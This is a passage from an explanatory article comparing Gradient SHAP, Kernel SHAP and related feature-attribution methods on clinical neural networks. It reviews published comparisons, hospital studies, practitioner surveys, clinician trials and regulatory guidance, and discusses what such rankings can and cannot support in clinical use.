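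In a larger network, the analyst should average this calculation over the background rows and repeat it with the other features at the patient's values. If the result changes, a third feature is involved. If every interaction involving the two swapped features is close to zero for every background row, the methods have almost no interaction effect to divide differently, and the analyst has probably missed a fault in an earlier step.

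## What direct comparisons have found

The three-feature network was built so that its feature ranking reverses between the two methods. Measuring how much they differ on trained networks requires experiments. A direct test would run Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP on the same network, explain the same output against the same background rows, and use enough samples for each method's attributions to stabilize. None of the studies below meets all these conditions, and only one includes Gradient SHAP.

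### Gradient SHAP and SHAP on the same networks

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained networks on simulated data in which each of 12 features contributed separately to the outcome:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1g(X_1)+\dots+\beta_{12}g(X_{12})+\varepsilon.$$

Four features had weak effects ($\beta=0.1$), four medium (0.4) and four strong (1). The function $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or had jumps, and further runs used binary and categorical features. For each kind of data, they trained 200 ReLU networks and explained 1,000 test rows per network. They ran Gradient SHAP and a model-agnostic SHAP estimator, each with 50 samples. They did not say whether the second estimator was Kernel SHAP or whether both methods used the same background rows. The networks predicted a number rather than a class, so they did not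 have to choose between explaining log-odds and probabilities.

For each feature, Koenen and Wright calculated the correlation across test rows between its attributions and its true effects, $\beta_jg(x_j)$. Gradient SHAP and SHAP attributions both correlated strongly with the true effects, especially the strong ones. They concluded that Gradient SHAP and similar methods approximate Shapley values quickly and accurately.

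That result was almost inevitable given the data. Both methods give identical attributions on an additive model, so they could differ only because of sampling noise and any interactions the networks had learned by mistake. The networks must have learned few such interactions on the linear data, because they explained 81% of the variance in the outcome, and the added noise limits any model to about 82%.

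The correlation also misses some changes in ranking. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each add their own value to the outcome, and their averages are 0 and 2, as in one of Koenen and Wright's examples. With a baseline of zeros, a row with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=2$ has attributions of 1 and 2. With the averages as the baseline, the attributions are 1 and 0, so $X_1$ ranks first instead of $X_2$. Yet $X_2$'s attributions under the two baselines differ by exactly 2 in every row, so their correlation is 1.

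A second experiment used rankings. Only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and the score for each row was the share of those 10 that a method placed in its top 10. Random rankings would average 0.5. The group of methods that includes Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP outperformed the model-agnostic SHAP estimator, probably because of sampling noise in the latter. If that estimator was Kernel SHAP, it used 50 of more than a million possible coalitions, and the noise would have caused some irrelevant features to be ranked above relevant ones. Integrated gradients with the average row as its single baseline also did markedly worse than Gradient SHAP on this task, although the two had hardly differed in the correlations.

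### Integrated gradients against Shapley values

Other researchers have compared Shapley values with integrated gradients, which uses a single baseline. Their comparisons show how differently the two approaches divide a trained network's interactions among features when the baseline is the same. They don't test Gradient SHAP, because averaging over background rows can shrink, enlarge or reverse the difference found with one row.

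In the oldest and best-matched of these comparisons, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) trained a fully connected network to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, sex and 16 voice measurements. With 18 features, they could evaluate all 262,144 coalitions and calculate exact Shapley values for 100 test samples. They also used two convolutional networks, one for 200-letter DNA sequences and one for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Calculating exact values was infeasible for these networks, so they sampled until the estimates stabilized, which took about 800,000 iterations for each DNA sequence.

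Within each dataset, all methods explained the same output against a baseline of zeros, and Kernel SHAP ran without feature selection. Ancona and colleagues measured each method's error relative to the Shapley values and its Spearman correlation with them, and plotted both against the number of network evaluations.

The paper that introduced Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation compared it with integrated gradients and sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP on the Parkinson's network. The new method treats the inputs from a random coalition as a probability distribution and passes the mean and variance through the network's layers. It came closer to the exact Shapley values than integrated gradients did. The sampling methods were less accurate than the new method at first, but became more accurate with many more evaluations. Extra steps do not help integrated gradients in the same way, because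 they bring it closer to its own exact values, which are not Shapley values.

The output and baseline were the same, so the remaining gap must come from how integrated gradients divides interactions among features. The paper shows the gap only as curves and does not report how often the top features swapped ranks.

On the digits, Kernel SHAP did worse than plain sampling of Shapley values. Ancona and colleagues suspected that its assumption of linearity was the cause. Linear regression only slows convergence, because it gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. In a smaller sample, interactions between pixels scatter the outputs around the fitted values, which causes errors. With 784 pixels, the regression also needs hundreds of coalitions to have a unique solution.

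In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) also attributed Kernel SHAP's errors to its linear model, and their results can be used to check that explanation. They built small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, and trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 100 units on the same data. They ran the Captum implementations on 1,000 test rows with a baseline of zeros, and repeated everything five times. The figures below are mean squared errors against reference attributions that they derived from each network's known behaviour.

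| Behaviour | Network | Integrated gradients | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Hand-built | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Weighted sum | Trained | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Conflicting features | Hand-built | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| Conflicting features | Trained | 0.060 | 0.574 | 0.068 |
| Interacting features | Hand-built | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Interacting features | Trained | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.074 |

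Shapley sampling averages each feature's contribution over random orders, so it estimates the same values as Kernel SHAP. With enough samples, the last two columns would match, but Kernel SHAP's error on conflicting features is more than eight times as large, which suggests too few coalitions. Lee and colleagues do not state how many they used. Captum's default of 25 would explain the result, because the conflict data have 20 features. Kernel SHAP's perfect score on the hand-built weighted sum doesn't show that it used enough coalitions. Without interactions, each feature contributes the same amount in every coalition, so even a small sample can recover the coefficients exactly.

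The comparison between integrated gradients and Shapley sampling needs a closer look at the reference attributions. In the conflict data, one feature can cancel the effect of another. As a clinical parallel, Lee and colleagues suggest a normal temperature, which usually lowers a patient's predicted risk but means little if the patient has just taken a drug for fever. A simple network with this kind of cancellation is

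$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100c),$$

where $x$ is a measurement between 0 and 1, and $c$ is 1 if the cancelling feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the interaction data, the second feature changes the weight of the first. The network $f=3x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100c)$ does this, because $x$ has a weight of 1 when $c=0$ and 3 when $c=1$.

For a patient with $x=1$ and $c=1$ and a baseline of zeros, the attributions are:

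| | Conflict: $x$, $c$ | Interaction: $x$, $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adding $x$ first | 1, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Adding $c$ first | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, −0.5 | 2, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The ReLU unit is off everywhere on the line from the baseline to the patient, as in the three-feature network that produced a complete reversal. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same attributions as adding $c$ first. The Shapley values are the average of the attributions from the two orders.

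*XAI-Units* computes its reference attributions by adding $x$ first for conflicting features and $c$ first for interacting ones. This choice explains why integrated gradients did worse than Shapley sampling on the hand-built conflict networks but scored perfectly on the hand-built interaction networks. With the opposite orders, integrated gradients would have scored perfectly on the conflicts and worse than Shapley sampling on the interactions. The errors measure closeness to the attributions from one chosen order, so they cannot show which method describes the network better.

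In the trained networks, which are more informative about ordinary MLPs, the error of integrated gradients on conflicting features fell from 0.175 to 0.060, close to the 0.068 for Shapley sampling. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the conflict over many units, so the gradient along the line is less often zero. A trained MLP may therefore rarely show as stark a contrast as a network built around a single unit. However, similar errors do not prove similar attributions, because two methods can err by the same amount in different directions.

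### References that define importance differently

A comparison with exact Shapley values also depends on how the coalition values are defined. *Explaining multivariate molecular diagnostic tests via Shapley values* (Roder, Maguire and colleagues, 2021) studied VeriStrat, a blood test in clinical use that classifies people with lung cancer as likely to have a good or a poor outcome. The test compares a person's eight protein measurements with those of 26 reference patients and uses the seven nearest matches to classify them, so it is not a neural network.

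Roder and colleagues used eight features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values by rerunning the classification with every subset for 256 patients. They scored a good result as 1, a poor one as −1 and the empty subset as 0. For 39% of the patients with a good result, every non-empty subset gave the same classification, so each feature received exactly 1/8. For these patients, Kernel SHAP gave two of the eight features nearly all the credit. Its mean squared difference from the exact values was 0.0455, a root-mean-square difference of about 0.21 per feature. By comparison, the eight attributions for a patient with a good result average 0.125.

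Roder and colleagues put Kernel SHAP's coalition values into the exact Shapley formula, so that difference did not come from sampling coalitions. Their own coalition values drop the absent features from the test, while Kernel SHAP fills them in with the reference patients' values. Roder and colleagues argue that the SHAP approximations must break at least one of Shapley's axioms, but Kernel SHAP's attributions satisfy the axioms for its own coalition values.

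The study therefore shows how much the treatment of absent features can matter in a real clinical test. It cannot show how Gradient SHAP would compare, because the test's output changes only in jumps and Gradient SHAP would give every measurement an attribution of zero.

A more fundamental objection applies to both methods. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that SHAP can give no credit to the one feature that determines a prediction. Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, it is −0.5 when $x_2=0$ and 1.5 when $x_2=1$. For a patient at (1, 1), averaging over the four equally likely combinations gives:

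| Features keeping the patient's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| $x_1$ | 1.00 |
| $x_2$ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Feature 1 raises the average by 0.25 if it enters first and lowers it by 0.25 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 gets 0.25, although changing it alone would not alter this patient's prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a different coalition value, which their tool nuSHAP uses. The value is 1 if fixing the coalition's features guarantees the same prediction, and 0 otherwise. With that definition, feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets a score of 0. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of rows.

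The objection also applies to Gradient SHAP, which gives the same 0 and 0.25 as Kernel SHAP on a model that interpolates between the four outputs and is linear in each feature. The two methods' rankings can therefore agree perfectly and still mislead someone who wants to know which feature guarantees the prediction. The same attributions are a defensible answer for someone asking what moved the prediction from the average of 0.75 to 1.

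Létoffé and colleagues also compared the top-five rankings from nuSHAP and the SHAP tool on 11 datasets, using rank-biased overlap with a persistence of 0.5. They reported essentially no correlation, which is too strong a summary for the decision trees, where the average overlap was about 0.7 on one dataset and 0.84 on the other. The only neural network, an image classifier tested on 20 handwritten digits, had an average overlap of 0. SHAP's exact, permutation and sampling explainers produced the SHAP rankings, so the experiment included neither Kernel SHAP nor Gradient SHAP. It compares two definitions of importance and does not measure how well two estimators of similar quantities agree.

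### Disagreement on real tabular data

Krishna and colleagues measured only how well different methods agreed with each other, with no reference attributions to compare them against. They trained a network with four hidden layers on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, to predict whether a commercial algorithm had rated each person high-risk. They trained another on German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features. They then compared Kernel SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction), and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, and integrated gradients.

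The comparison used a large amount of computation for both methods. On COMPAS, Kernel SHAP used all 128 coalitions, so its values were exact. On German Credit, it used 3,000 coalitions. Integrated gradients used 1,500 steps on both datasets. The paper does not state the baselines or whether the methods explained probabilities or log-odds, so these may have differed between the methods.

On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Agreement was lower on German Credit. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is partly because more features allow more possible orders. Chance agreement is indeed lower with more features, since two random rankings put the same feature in a given position one time in seven with the COMPAS features but one time in 20 with the German Credit features. Similarly, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) found in *Dynamic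 Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that agreement on a text classifier depended on how many top words they compared.

On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. The second also accounts for how far the feature's value is from a reference point. A feature with a steep gradient and a value close to the reference can therefore rank first under the first pair and last under the second.

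Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on COMPAS using methods designed for neural networks and their own network, which predicted whether a person reoffended within two years. Across people, each feature's attributions correlated strongly between methods, except for methods based on plain gradients. However, the methods often ranked features differently for the same person. A different baseline can produce this pattern by shifting all of a feature's attributions by the same amount, but dividing interactions differently can also change rankings while leaving the correlations high. Rerunning the methods with a shared baseline would separate the two explanations, but Koenen and Wright do not report doing this on COMPAS.

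### How practitioners respond

Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought that attribution values from different methods can't be compared directly. For example, they said, LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP values sum to a probability. This objection does not apply to Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP, whose attributions have the same units and the same total when both methods explain the same output using the same background.

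In a separate online study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network. In 68% of their responses, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The paper's main text describes the examples as covering various levels of agreement, but according to the appendix, each pair came from the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. If the appendix is right, typical pairs would disagree more than these did.

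When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the explanations or answer "it depends". They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it and gradient times input in only 7%. Their reasons seldom concerned the network. A third of the reasons were about a method's theory or how recent its paper was, another third were that one result fitted the participant's intuition better, and about 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants who chose Kernel SHAP cited familiarity more often than the belief that it is a better algorithm.

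The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no method at all. It comes from the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements in their work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used measures of how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. One participant wrote that data scientists resolve disagreements by "picking their favorite algorithm". The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but the answers show that experienced users can lack a procedure.

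None of the pairs included Gradient SHAP. The participants saw bar charts and short descriptions of the methods. They could not rerun anything or check the baselines, the output scale or the sampling noise, so preferring a familiar method was understandable. The study did not test what they would do with access to the model and a list of checks.

### What the disagreement shows

Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement between the methods is "mainly caused by different baselines", which make the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues present the disagreement as a practical problem that users have no principled way to resolve.

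The COMPAS results give the first reading some support, because the methods that agreed measured the same kind of quantity. Krishna and colleagues also found disagreement on logistic regression, at a level similar to or lower than on the neural network. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly on the log-odds of a logistic regression if they share a baseline. If they disagreed there, the baseline, the output scale or the settings must have differed.

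Software faults can also contribute. Lee and colleagues found that Captum's version of DeepLIFT, another attribution method, gave large attributions to features that could not affect the prediction. The error fell from 62.9 to 0 when they explained the correct layer and applied the normalisation that the method's inventors recommended.

The evidence does not fully support the word "mainly", though. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulations had no interactions, so the simulations could not test the main alternative cause. The Parkinson's network is direct evidence that baselines are not the whole explanation, because integrated gradients and the exact Shapley values differed there even with the same baseline and output.

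The second reading rests on what users report, and it can be true whatever causes the disagreement. Two conflicting charts are a problem for a data scientist even if the cause is a mismatched baseline. At least one participant in the online study had worked out part of the answer, writing that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare the case with a baseline individual or to understand the model's behaviour near that case. Koenen and Wright base their argument on the same distinction.

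None of these studies measured how much Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP still disagree on a clinical MLP with interactions when they share background rows. The 18-feature Parkinson's network would be small enough to test this. With 100 background rows, exact Shapley values would take about 26 million network evaluations per patient. At the speed Hwang and colleagues achieved on one graphics processor, this would take about 40 minutes per patient, or less than a day and a half for 50 patients.

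## What a ranking can support in clinical use

Researchers use feature rankings to check a network for faulty inputs, to choose variables for a smaller model, to suggest risk factors and to explain one patient's risk to a clinician. Flagging a suspicious input requires much less precision than explaining a patient's risk, so the value of agreement between Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP depends on how the ranking is used.

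Agreement is never strong evidence on its own, because both methods use the same network, background rows and input, and an error in any of these can affect both rankings. Suppose a network adds 0.3 to the log-odds for every mmol/L of lactate, and the background average is 2 mmol/L. A laboratory reports a patient's lactate as 18 mg/dL, which is a normal 2 mmol/L, but the 18 enters the network unconverted. Both methods then attribute 0.3 × (18 − 2) = 4.8 to lactate and rank it first, even though the patient's lactate is normal.

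The two methods have to agree wherever the network has no interactions. If their rankings agree, the order therefore does not depend on how a method divides interactions, and it is probably not due to noise. A disagreement that remains after the checks on output, background and sampling is more informative. In that case, a claim about the order of those features is justified only if it names the method.

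### What recent papers report

Many readers will see a clinical ranking as a single Kernel SHAP chart. *Machine Learning-Based Early Prediction of Gestational Diabetes Using First-Trimester Laboratory Parameters* reports a Kernel SHAP analysis of an MLP that used 100 background rows and explained 50 of the 2,000 test patients. The abstract ranks family history of diabetes first by mean absolute attribution, but the results section ranks HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over the previous months, first and family history second. The paper treats the consistent patterns across the 50 patients as a sign that the rankings are robust, but it reports no rerun with another background, so readers cannot tell whether the order of the top two features is stable.

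The data were also synthetic. The researchers wrote rules that raised the probability of diabetes when HbA1c and other values crossed fixed thresholds, then trained the network on the resulting data. They acknowledge that the model largely recovered relationships they had programmed.

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for stroke risk prediction*, also used KernelExplainer with 100 background rows for their MLP. The MLP gave more weight to smoking and socioeconomic status than their tree-based models did, which they attributed to the models' different abilities to capture interactions. But they explained the tree-based models with TreeExplainer, a different SHAP estimator, and reported no reruns, so the difference could come from the model, the estimator or noise.

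In *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked their ranking with a second method. For their best model, a logistic regression, the SHAP and LIME rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. They noted that two methods applied to a linear model will largely agree by construction, so they also compared Kernel SHAP and LIME on an MLP with 11 inputs. They reported a correlation of 0.97, though the ranks they print give 0.98.

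That is better practice than a single run, but the MLP was also an easy case. The study had no record of later injuries. Zhou and colleagues labelled an athlete high-risk when a weighted sum of eight of the inputs, plus a little random noise, exceeded the group's median. A network trained on such a label gains little from learning interactions, and without interactions most attribution methods give similar rankings. On the MLP, Kernel SHAP ranked the eight inputs in order of their weights, from hip adduction angle at 0.20 down to Achilles tendon stiffness at 0.06, and ranked the three inputs outside the sum last. The result confirms that the software could recover a known additive rule, but it is weak evidence that the methods would agree on a network trained to predict real injuries.

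### Two hospital studies in Queensland

In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues compared three global rankings on electronic medical records from two Australian hospitals: SHAP, the coefficients of a logistic regression, and Deep Taylor decomposition, which passes a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs. The two tasks were to predict which children would return to hospital within 30 days and which adults on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours.

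They describe the agreement as generally poor to moderate. Their lists of the top five features give these overlaps, with the number of features at the same rank in brackets:

| Rankings compared | Readmission | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and regression coefficients | 3 (1) | 2 (2) |
| SHAP and Deep Taylor | 1 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Regression coefficients and Deep Taylor | 2 (1) | 1 (0) |

All three rankings put the number of previous inpatient stays first for readmission. For deterioration, SHAP and the regression put length of stay first, while Deep Taylor put the patient's level of consciousness first.

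These overlaps can reflect differences between the models as well as between the explanation methods, because each ranking came from a different model. The coefficients came from the regression, the Deep Taylor ranking from a convolutional network, and the SHAP ranking evidently from a boosted-tree model. Even a perfect explanation method would give three different rankings if the three models relied on different features. To separate the two causes, Brankovic and colleagues would have had to apply several methods to one model.

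Encoding also accounts for some of the mismatch. SHAP's readmission list contains "elective status: not assigned" and Deep Taylor's contains "elective status: emergency". Both columns encode the same variable, and merging them would raise the overlap from one feature to two. Brankovic and colleagues also built the global rankings by summing each patient's explanations, without saying whether they took absolute values first, so features that raise the prediction for some patients and lower it for others may rank too low.

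Brankovic and colleagues then compared the lists with predictors that experts had chosen. For readmission, senior health administrators had suggested previous inpatient stays, previous emergency visits, age, socioeconomic status and whether the stay lasted more than a day. Brankovic and colleagues counted one of these in the regression's top five and at least three in each of the other lists. The Deep Taylor list contains three, but the SHAP list has only two clear matches, previous inpatient stays and length of stay.

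A feature ranking that matches expert opinion makes a model easier to accept, but the match doesn't show that the explanation is accurate. If a network relies on an administrative code, an accurate explanation should rank that code high, even though the experts' list of important features will not contain it.

### Checking for leaked or implausible inputs

A ranking can help find leaked inputs, which carry information that would not exist yet when the model makes its prediction, such as a code that staff enter after a patient dies. The ranking only has to bring the input to someone's attention. "Elective status: not assigned" ranked third in the Queensland SHAP list, so an auditor would want to know which children have that code and when the hospital enters it.

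Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use marks specific to each hospital's X-rays. They also describe a model that assigned people with asthma a lower risk of complications, because it didn't account for the intensive treatment they usually receive. In a case like the asthma model, a reader can spot the problem from the sign of the attribution, which shows asthma lowering the predicted risk.

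An auditor should follow up any suspicious input that either method ranks high, even if the other ranks it low. If both rank it high, the auditor can be somewhat more confident that the network uses it, however interactions are divided among the inputs. In the three-feature network whose rankings reversed, Gradient SHAP ranked feature 2 last, so an audit that used only Gradient SHAP could have missed that feature if it had been a leak.

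An input that ranks low under both methods can still strongly affect predictions for a few patients. Suppose a late billing code appears in 1% of records and adds 3 to the log-odds. With a representative background, its attribution is +2.97 for patients who have the code and −0.03 for everyone else, so its mean absolute attribution is only about 0.06. Ranking features by their largest attribution for any one patient would reveal the code, but only if the explained patients included someone who had it. A random sample of 50 patients has about a 60% chance of including no one with the code.

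Confirming a leak requires evidence beyond the ranking. The analyst can check when staff recorded the value, then retrain the model without it and measure how far accuracy falls. Causation hardly matters when looking for leaks, because a leaked code can predict the outcome very well without affecting anyone's health.

### Choosing variables

Hospitals prefer models that need fewer measurements, so researchers often keep only the top-ranked variables. But an attribution measures how much the trained network uses a variable, while the decision to drop it depends on how well a new network would perform without it.

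When variables are redundant, Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP can agree completely on a ranking that is a bad guide to which variables to discard. Suppose a network's log-odds are $0.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.6x_3$, where all three variables have the same spread, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and $x_3$ is independent of them. Both methods rank $x_3$ first. Discarding only $x_1$ doesn't hurt predictions, because a retrained network can give $x_2$ a weight of 1. But discarding both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two lowest-ranked variables, removes the strongest signal in the data.

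Missing values can also make an important feature rank low. In the gestational diabetes study, the rules for the synthetic data raised the probability of diabetes by 40 percentage points if any glucose tolerance result crossed its diagnostic threshold, but fasting glucose from that test ranked near the bottom by SHAP. Imputation is the likely reason, as in the earlier lactate example, because the researchers entered zero for the 70.5% of the 10,000 women who had no test. Dropping the test because of this ranking would remove one of the strongest signals for the women who had it.

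Agreement between the two methods is most useful for the lowest-ranked variables. If a variable's attribution is close to zero under both methods for every patient and against a varied background, the network probably makes little use of it, and it is a good candidate for removal. If the methods disagree near the cut-off, the ranking is not enough to choose which variable to keep. In both cases the analyst should retrain with and without the variable and compare accuracy on patients whose data were not used to make the choice. As Padmanabhan and colleagues note, agreement between importance rankings does not indicate predictive performance.

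A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. The number of vital signs that nurses recorded appeared in two of the three Queensland lists for deterioration, presumably because nurses take measurements more often when they are worried about a patient. The count may improve the predictions, but recording fewer vital signs would not make patients safer.

### Suggesting risk factors

Tang and colleagues' chart for a single patient shows how the network's inputs moved its output, a stroke prediction. They describe the chart as showing "the causal contribution" to that prediction, which encourages readers to take the ranking as a list of what causes the disease, as readers of clinical papers often do.

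Neither method can show whether changing a feature would change a patient's outcome. Suppose that in each of two hospitals, 5% of ventilated patients die and 0.5% of the others do. In the first, a faulty ventilation protocol causes the extra deaths. In the second, doctors ventilate the patients who are already sickest, and ventilation saves some of them. Neither hospital has recorded how sick the patients were. A network trained to predict death from ventilator use alone learns the same two risks in both hospitals. If half the background patients are ventilated, both methods attribute 5 − 2.75 = 2.25 percentage points to ventilation for every ventilated patient in either hospital, even though stopping ventilation would save lives in the first and cause more deaths in the second.

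Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP use only the network and the background rows, which can be the same even when the causal relationships are opposite. Their rankings therefore cannot show what causes an outcome, and running both methods, drawing more samples, or using a better measure of agreement does not change this. Kao and colleagues' ranking for deaths after heart surgery placed ventilator use second, but this does not show that withholding ventilators would prevent deaths.

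If Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP agree on a surprising variable's rank, that rank is less likely to result from how one method divides interactions between features, so the variable is a somewhat better candidate for a proper study. If they disagree, a statement such as "lactate is the network's most important predictor" needs to name the method. Retraining on new patients is a harder test because it can change the ranking even when both methods agree on each network.

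*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* describes its SHAP rankings more cautiously, as "hypothesis-generating and model-specific", and warns that they may be sensitive to sampling variation in a small group from one hospital. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) also states that SHAP is not evidence of causal effects. It recommends checking influential predictors against medical knowledge, ideally with a diagram of the assumed causes. That check can expose an implausible predictor, but ventilation would pass it in both invented hospitals because both explanations are medically plausible.

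### Explaining one patient's risk

The bedside is the hardest setting for a ranking, because the reader may act on the first item in the list.

In the gestational diabetes study, for example, the network predicted an 81.5% chance of diabetes for one woman, against an average prediction of 59.8%. Family history added 17 percentage points and age added 7, while her below-average HbA1c subtracted 3. These contributions explain why her prediction is about 22 points above the average for an unusually high-risk group, but not why it is far above the 10% that the researchers took as the starting prevalence. A clinician who wants to compare her with ordinary pregnancies would need a different background.

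A feature ranking may not help a doctor decide what to do next, which is usually what the doctor wants to know. Nobody can change a patient's age or family history. Even for a value that treatment can change, such as lactate, the attribution describes how the network's output changes when someone edits that number in the input. Lowering a patient's lactate with a drug is a different change and has other effects on the body.

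If both methods put the same feature first, by a margin well above the run-to-run noise, the display can reasonably present that feature as the main basis for the network's estimate. If they put different features first, the display should not present a single main reason, but it could show both features as leading contributors, without an order. When the methods disagree about a feature's sign, as they did for bicarbonate in the five-feature example, the display should not show that feature as raising or lowering the risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, who are often the ones a doctor most needs help with.

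### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Clinicians tend to like SHAP charts. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heartbeats increased their trust in the prediction, and 9 said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. More trust is an improvement only if the prediction is reliable, and the survey collected opinions about a few prepared examples but recorded no diagnoses.

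*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports that many of the cardiovascular staff interviewed liked the charts because they matched clinical experience. One said of the top-ranked blood marker, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Krishna and colleagues similarly found that data scientists often chose between conflicting explanations by intuition. If users prefer whichever ranking fits their expectations, a display that offers both methods could let them pick the one they already believe.

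Studies of actual decisions give mixed results. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is the largest of those described here. In this randomised survey, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, so the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. They were heat maps on the X-rays rather than feature rankings.

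In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings. They worked unaided, with AI suggestions alone, or with suggestions and explanations, and received the help either from the start or in a later review. In the review setting, median accuracy on individual events was about 30% higher with explained suggestions than with unexplained ones. Explanations and later reviews took more time, and most participants preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

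This result is encouraging, but the attributions may not explain all of it. The version with explanations also showed the network's confidence and decision threshold, either of which could help someone judge a doubtful event. The attributions came from DeepLIFT, and the screen left out all negative ones. The clear advantage over unaided experts appeared when Kraft and colleagues scored everyone against the clinical standard used to train the network, and this scoring favours anyone who follows the network's suggestions.

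*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a smaller effect. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose plus an explanation. The researchers compared these choices with an expert panel's and found only a slight, non-significant improvement in their test of the explanations. With eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

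Kraft and colleagues' review of earlier work helps explain the mixed results. In one study, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. Two other studies indicated that explanations can make people worse at noticing the AI's errors. The review also cites counts showing that only about 5% of evaluations of explanation methods observe real users doing their real tasks. None of these trials compared Gradient SHAP with Kernel SHAP, so nobody has shown that a disagreement between them changes what a clinician does, or that telling clinicians about it would help.

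### The argument over patient-level explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the best-known case against relying on such explanations in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They argued that an explanation is an approximation that can be wrong, and that a clinician has no reliable way to tell when it is. People also tend to read a plausible explanation as confirmation that the model is right. Medicine already uses drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. On this view, a hospital should likewise ask for thorough validation of the model and keep explanations for developers and auditors.

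The disagreement between Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP supports part of this argument. Both methods are defensible, but they can identify different features as the main reason for the same patient's prediction, and neither chart would show the reader that they disagree.

Zhang and colleagues are more permissive. They accept explanations of complex models if researchers test the explanations' stability, report them openly and validate the model clinically. They also want a simpler, directly readable model as a benchmark, to show whether the complex model justifies its extra opacity. Kraft and colleagues' results also give this position some support, since professionals did better in one setting when they could see more of the network's reasoning.

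The two sides are closer than the title of Ghassemi and colleagues' paper suggests, as both put validation first. They still disagree about whether a clinician can use a patient-level explanation to catch a bad prediction. The unconverted lactate result is a favourable case for explanations, since an attribution of 4.8 for one blood test would make most doctors look at the value. But a display that flagged a lactate of 18 would catch the same error without any attribution. Trials of explanations should compare them with that simpler display.

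### What the guidance asks

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software that advises clinicians as a medical device. Its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, describes which software does not count as a device. It follows a 2022 version that critics said held back new products with unnecessary conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

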